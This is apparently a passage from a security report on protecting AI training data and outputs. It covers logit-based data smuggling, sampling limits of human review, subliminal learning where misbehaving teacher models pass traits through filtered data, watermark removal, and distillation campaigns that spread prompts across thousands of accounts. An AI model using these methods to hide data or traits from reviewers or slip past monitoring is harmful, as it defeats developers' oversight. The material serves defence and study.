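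Logits are much harder to check. Suppose the developer sends 64 sampled logits with each of the set's 10 billion tokens, and an attacker controls the last bit of each stored value. The attacker could then hide 64 bits (8 bytes) per token, or 80 GB in total, which is 4% of the weights. A human reader would see only lists of plausible numbers. Approval to send text should therefore not extend to logits from the same run. ASD says more generally that a risk assessment for one use of a gateway doesn't automatically transfer to another.

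There are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so according to ASD, a gateway that handles complex data can only reduce the bandwidth an attacker has to smuggle data out. ASD adds that keyword filters alone won't stop someone who is deliberately taking data out.

### What human reviewers can establish

People can read only a sample of either dataset. At 400 tokens a minute, a full-time reader gets through 192,000 tokens a day and would need about 52,000 working days to read the whole post-training set, or 237 years at 220 days a year. The trillion-token pretraining set would take 100 times as long.

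If a fraction p of the records is bad and reviewers read n records at random, the chance that they see at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Reading 3,000 of the million records takes 156 working days, and reading 30,000 takes about seven years of one person's time.

| Bad records in the million | Chance of finding one in 3,000 | Chance of finding one in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | almost 100% |
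| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |

Finding no bad records in a sample of 3,000 is good evidence that fewer than one record in a thousand is bad. A sample that size is enough to catch a systematic mistake, such as a job that attached internal documents to every prompt. It could easily miss a few stolen passwords or a single dangerous protocol. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise bad records and that a machine outside the attacker's control picks the sample.

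Software can read every record and pass the suspicious ones to people. If a classifier flags one in a thousand of a million records, reviewers need 52 working days to read the 1,000 it flags. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a similar arrangement for incoming data. Automated screening quarantines doubtful material, and people review either all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the screening works. For outgoing data, reviewers should also read some records that the classifier passed, because reading only the flagged ones can't show what it missed.

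### Traits that pass through content filters

People and classifiers both look for content they can recognise, but a dataset can change a student model in ways that have no visible connection to the text. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student, which was a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

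More worryingly, teacher models fine-tuned to behave badly in general also passed on that behavior through numbers, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations. Computer code and mathematical reasoning also carried traits.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting weights that the teacher and student share. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also moves a little towards the teacher's other traits. The proof requires a shared starting point, and in the original experiments traits did not pass between models that started from different random weights.

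To test ordinary prose, Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal while paraphrasing 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy. Training a student model on 10,000 of these raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points when every sentence said something unpleasant about dolphins. Much synthetic pretraining data consists of paraphrased web pages, so a developer can't assume that a faithful paraphrase carries only the meaning of the original.

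*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that social biases passed to a student through neutral stories and code.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect depended on the size of the adapter (LoRA is the usual kind) and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model named the wolf 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with an empty one. Before training, the figure was 9%.

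Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, with 160 million parameters. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights. The table shows how often a student's preference rose above that of every control student, and by how much when it did. The first four rows are for pairs of 160-million-parameter Pythia models.

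| Teacher and student | Share of runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

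A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The risk should be highest when a developer trains a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, as in multi-teacher distillation. A smaller student usually has different starting weights, so the effect should typically be weaker, but one pair of models that differed in both size and starting weights still showed a gain of 61 points.

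A teacher model can pass a preference to a student while sending only token probabilities and no text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities, so a filter on the teacher's writing would have had nothing to examine. The preference still transferred, even when the teacher returned only its ten most likely tokens at each position. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

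A clean content review therefore doesn't show that a dataset is safe to train on. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This works for traits that someone thinks to test for.

Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for unknown ones. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and records how the weights change each time. Skills vary between datasets, since a coding set teaches more programming than a chat set does, but a trait of the teacher should appear about equally in all of them. The method divides the average change by how much it varies:

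trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change,

where S is a matrix that describes the variation between datasets. In a simplified case, suppose a coding skill has an average change of 5 and a variance of 4, while a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill gets a score of 1.25 and the trait gets 100. The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it brought up the hidden animal in reply to unrelated questions, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

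The method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure. It has been tried only on animal preferences. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that the direction in which a dataset would push the student's weights correlates with the trait they had added to the teacher. This might let a developer audit the data before training on it. Either check could run inside the cluster before the data leaves.

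### Storing the data after release

Once the post-training set is on an ordinary office network, a thief with a connection of one gigabit a second can copy it in just over five minutes. Putting the set behind a separate outbound limit would not help much, because the set is so small. A limit of 1 GB a day would make copying take 40 days, the same as for the weights. But a thief who compressed the text to 1.45 bits per token, as Rinberg and colleagues did with chat, would shrink the set to 1.8 GB and could copy it out in under two days.

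In the SL5 draft, the isolated network around the Weight Enclaves can span several sites joined by encrypted links, so a developer can generate the data in one building and train the student model in another without putting either on the internet. Every machine that can reach protected information has to be in a hardened area. Only people with the highest clearance may enter that area unescorted, and they have to enter in pairs.

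The isolated network has looser rules for software than the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues allow researchers and AI-written experiments to run code there without full human review, provided it runs in confined environments. Much of this code could reach a training set stored on a shared drive in that network. A developer should store the set where only the approved training job can read it, and log every read.

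Each copy of a dataset needs the same protection as the original, so restricting copies matters. Researchers often copy a dataset to try a new filter or train a second student, and a year later the developer may not know how many copies exist. The developer can encrypt the dataset and issue each training job a key that expires when the job ends. The enclave can keep the master copy, which uses no outbound bandwidth until someone needs it again. Researchers who only want to see what the data looks like can have a few hundred records.

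These measures make the data harder to steal, but they can't protect it as well as the cluster protects the weights. This is a good reason to train the student model inside the cluster if theft of the dataset would be very damaging.

### Marking data so that its use can be traced

A developer can mark a dataset to try to recognise a model that someone has trained on a stolen copy. One method is a text watermark, in which the generating software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice this bias, but a student model trained on the text learns a weaker form of it.

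To test a suspect model, the developer has it write n tokens and counts g, the number from the favoured half. Without the watermark, g should be close to n/2. The test statistic is

z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2).

If the model chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time, 100,000 tokens give g = 51,000 and z = 6.3. Chance alone would produce a z that high less than once in a billion tests, as long as the developer excludes repeated phrases to avoid counting the same choice many times.

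The evidence is encouraging when the thief doesn't try to remove the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected training on watermarked text when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. They had access to the suspect model's weights, which a developer would have only if the thief published them.

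A thief who expects a watermark can probably remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) completely removed the watermark a student model would otherwise inherit, either by paraphrasing the training data in a way that targeted the watermark or by cancelling the watermark's bias as the trained student generated text. The second method preserved what the student had learned.

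Finding the mark doesn't prove theft either. Text from commercial models is common on the web, as DeepSeek found in its own pretraining data, so a rival could pick up a watermark from public pages. The developer should use a separate key for each internal dataset and never use those keys for text generated for customers. It could also plant a few hundred made-up questions with arbitrary answers, different in each authorised copy. If a suspect model gave the answers from one copy, that would suggest where the leak happened, though a thief who filters the data may discard these records without noticing them.

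Marks are useful for investigating a leak and perhaps for deterring an employee from leaking data, but they don't help against a thief who trains a model on the data and never lets outsiders query it.

### Outputs sold to customers

A developer can keep its own training data on an isolated network, but it has to give customers their answers. The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that US AI companies take three measures against unauthorised distillation:

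- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Signs include new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and subscriptions with the traffic of a large company.
- Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less for training.
- Share intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each.

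The third measure addresses how the campaigns work. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of real customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Accounts linked to DeepSeek were identifiable by their shared payment methods and the coordinated timing of their requests. A developer can see these patterns only by comparing accounts.

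Each account in a distillation campaign may send only a few prompts, as OpenAI found in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July the number of users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign that day.

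No limit on individual accounts would have caught users who sent four prompts each, so detection depended on recognising the same pattern across thousands of accounts. Detection came fairly quickly after the traffic surged, but 16,000 prompts is already more than the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. No outside party has reported how many of the prompts worked or whether anyone trained a model on the results.

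OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded network monitoring and fixed the flaw the operators had used. It says other companies' models have the same weakness, so it also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this, and the company told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

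All of these defences affect honest users, because distillers are rare and many customers resemble them. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 9,000 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. The honest customers it flagged would tend to have unusual but legitimate work, such as classifying 50,000 documents with one prompt template or running a large benchmark.

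A flagged customer who loses access knows about it and can appeal, but one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out, and may deploy a faulty program or publish a wrong benchmark score. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. This is easiest with changes that leave the answer intact, such as showing a summary of the reasoning. Deliberately wrong or weakened answers are hard to justify unless the evidence against an account is strong enough to ban it, and in most such cases a ban would be simpler.

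Identity checks are more open, but they burden some customers more than others. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and new companies are also the customers least likely to have the paperwork. If companies share intelligence and one wrongly flags a customer, others may refuse that customer too. Companies that exchange lists of flagged customers should record the evidence for each entry and give people a way to correct it.
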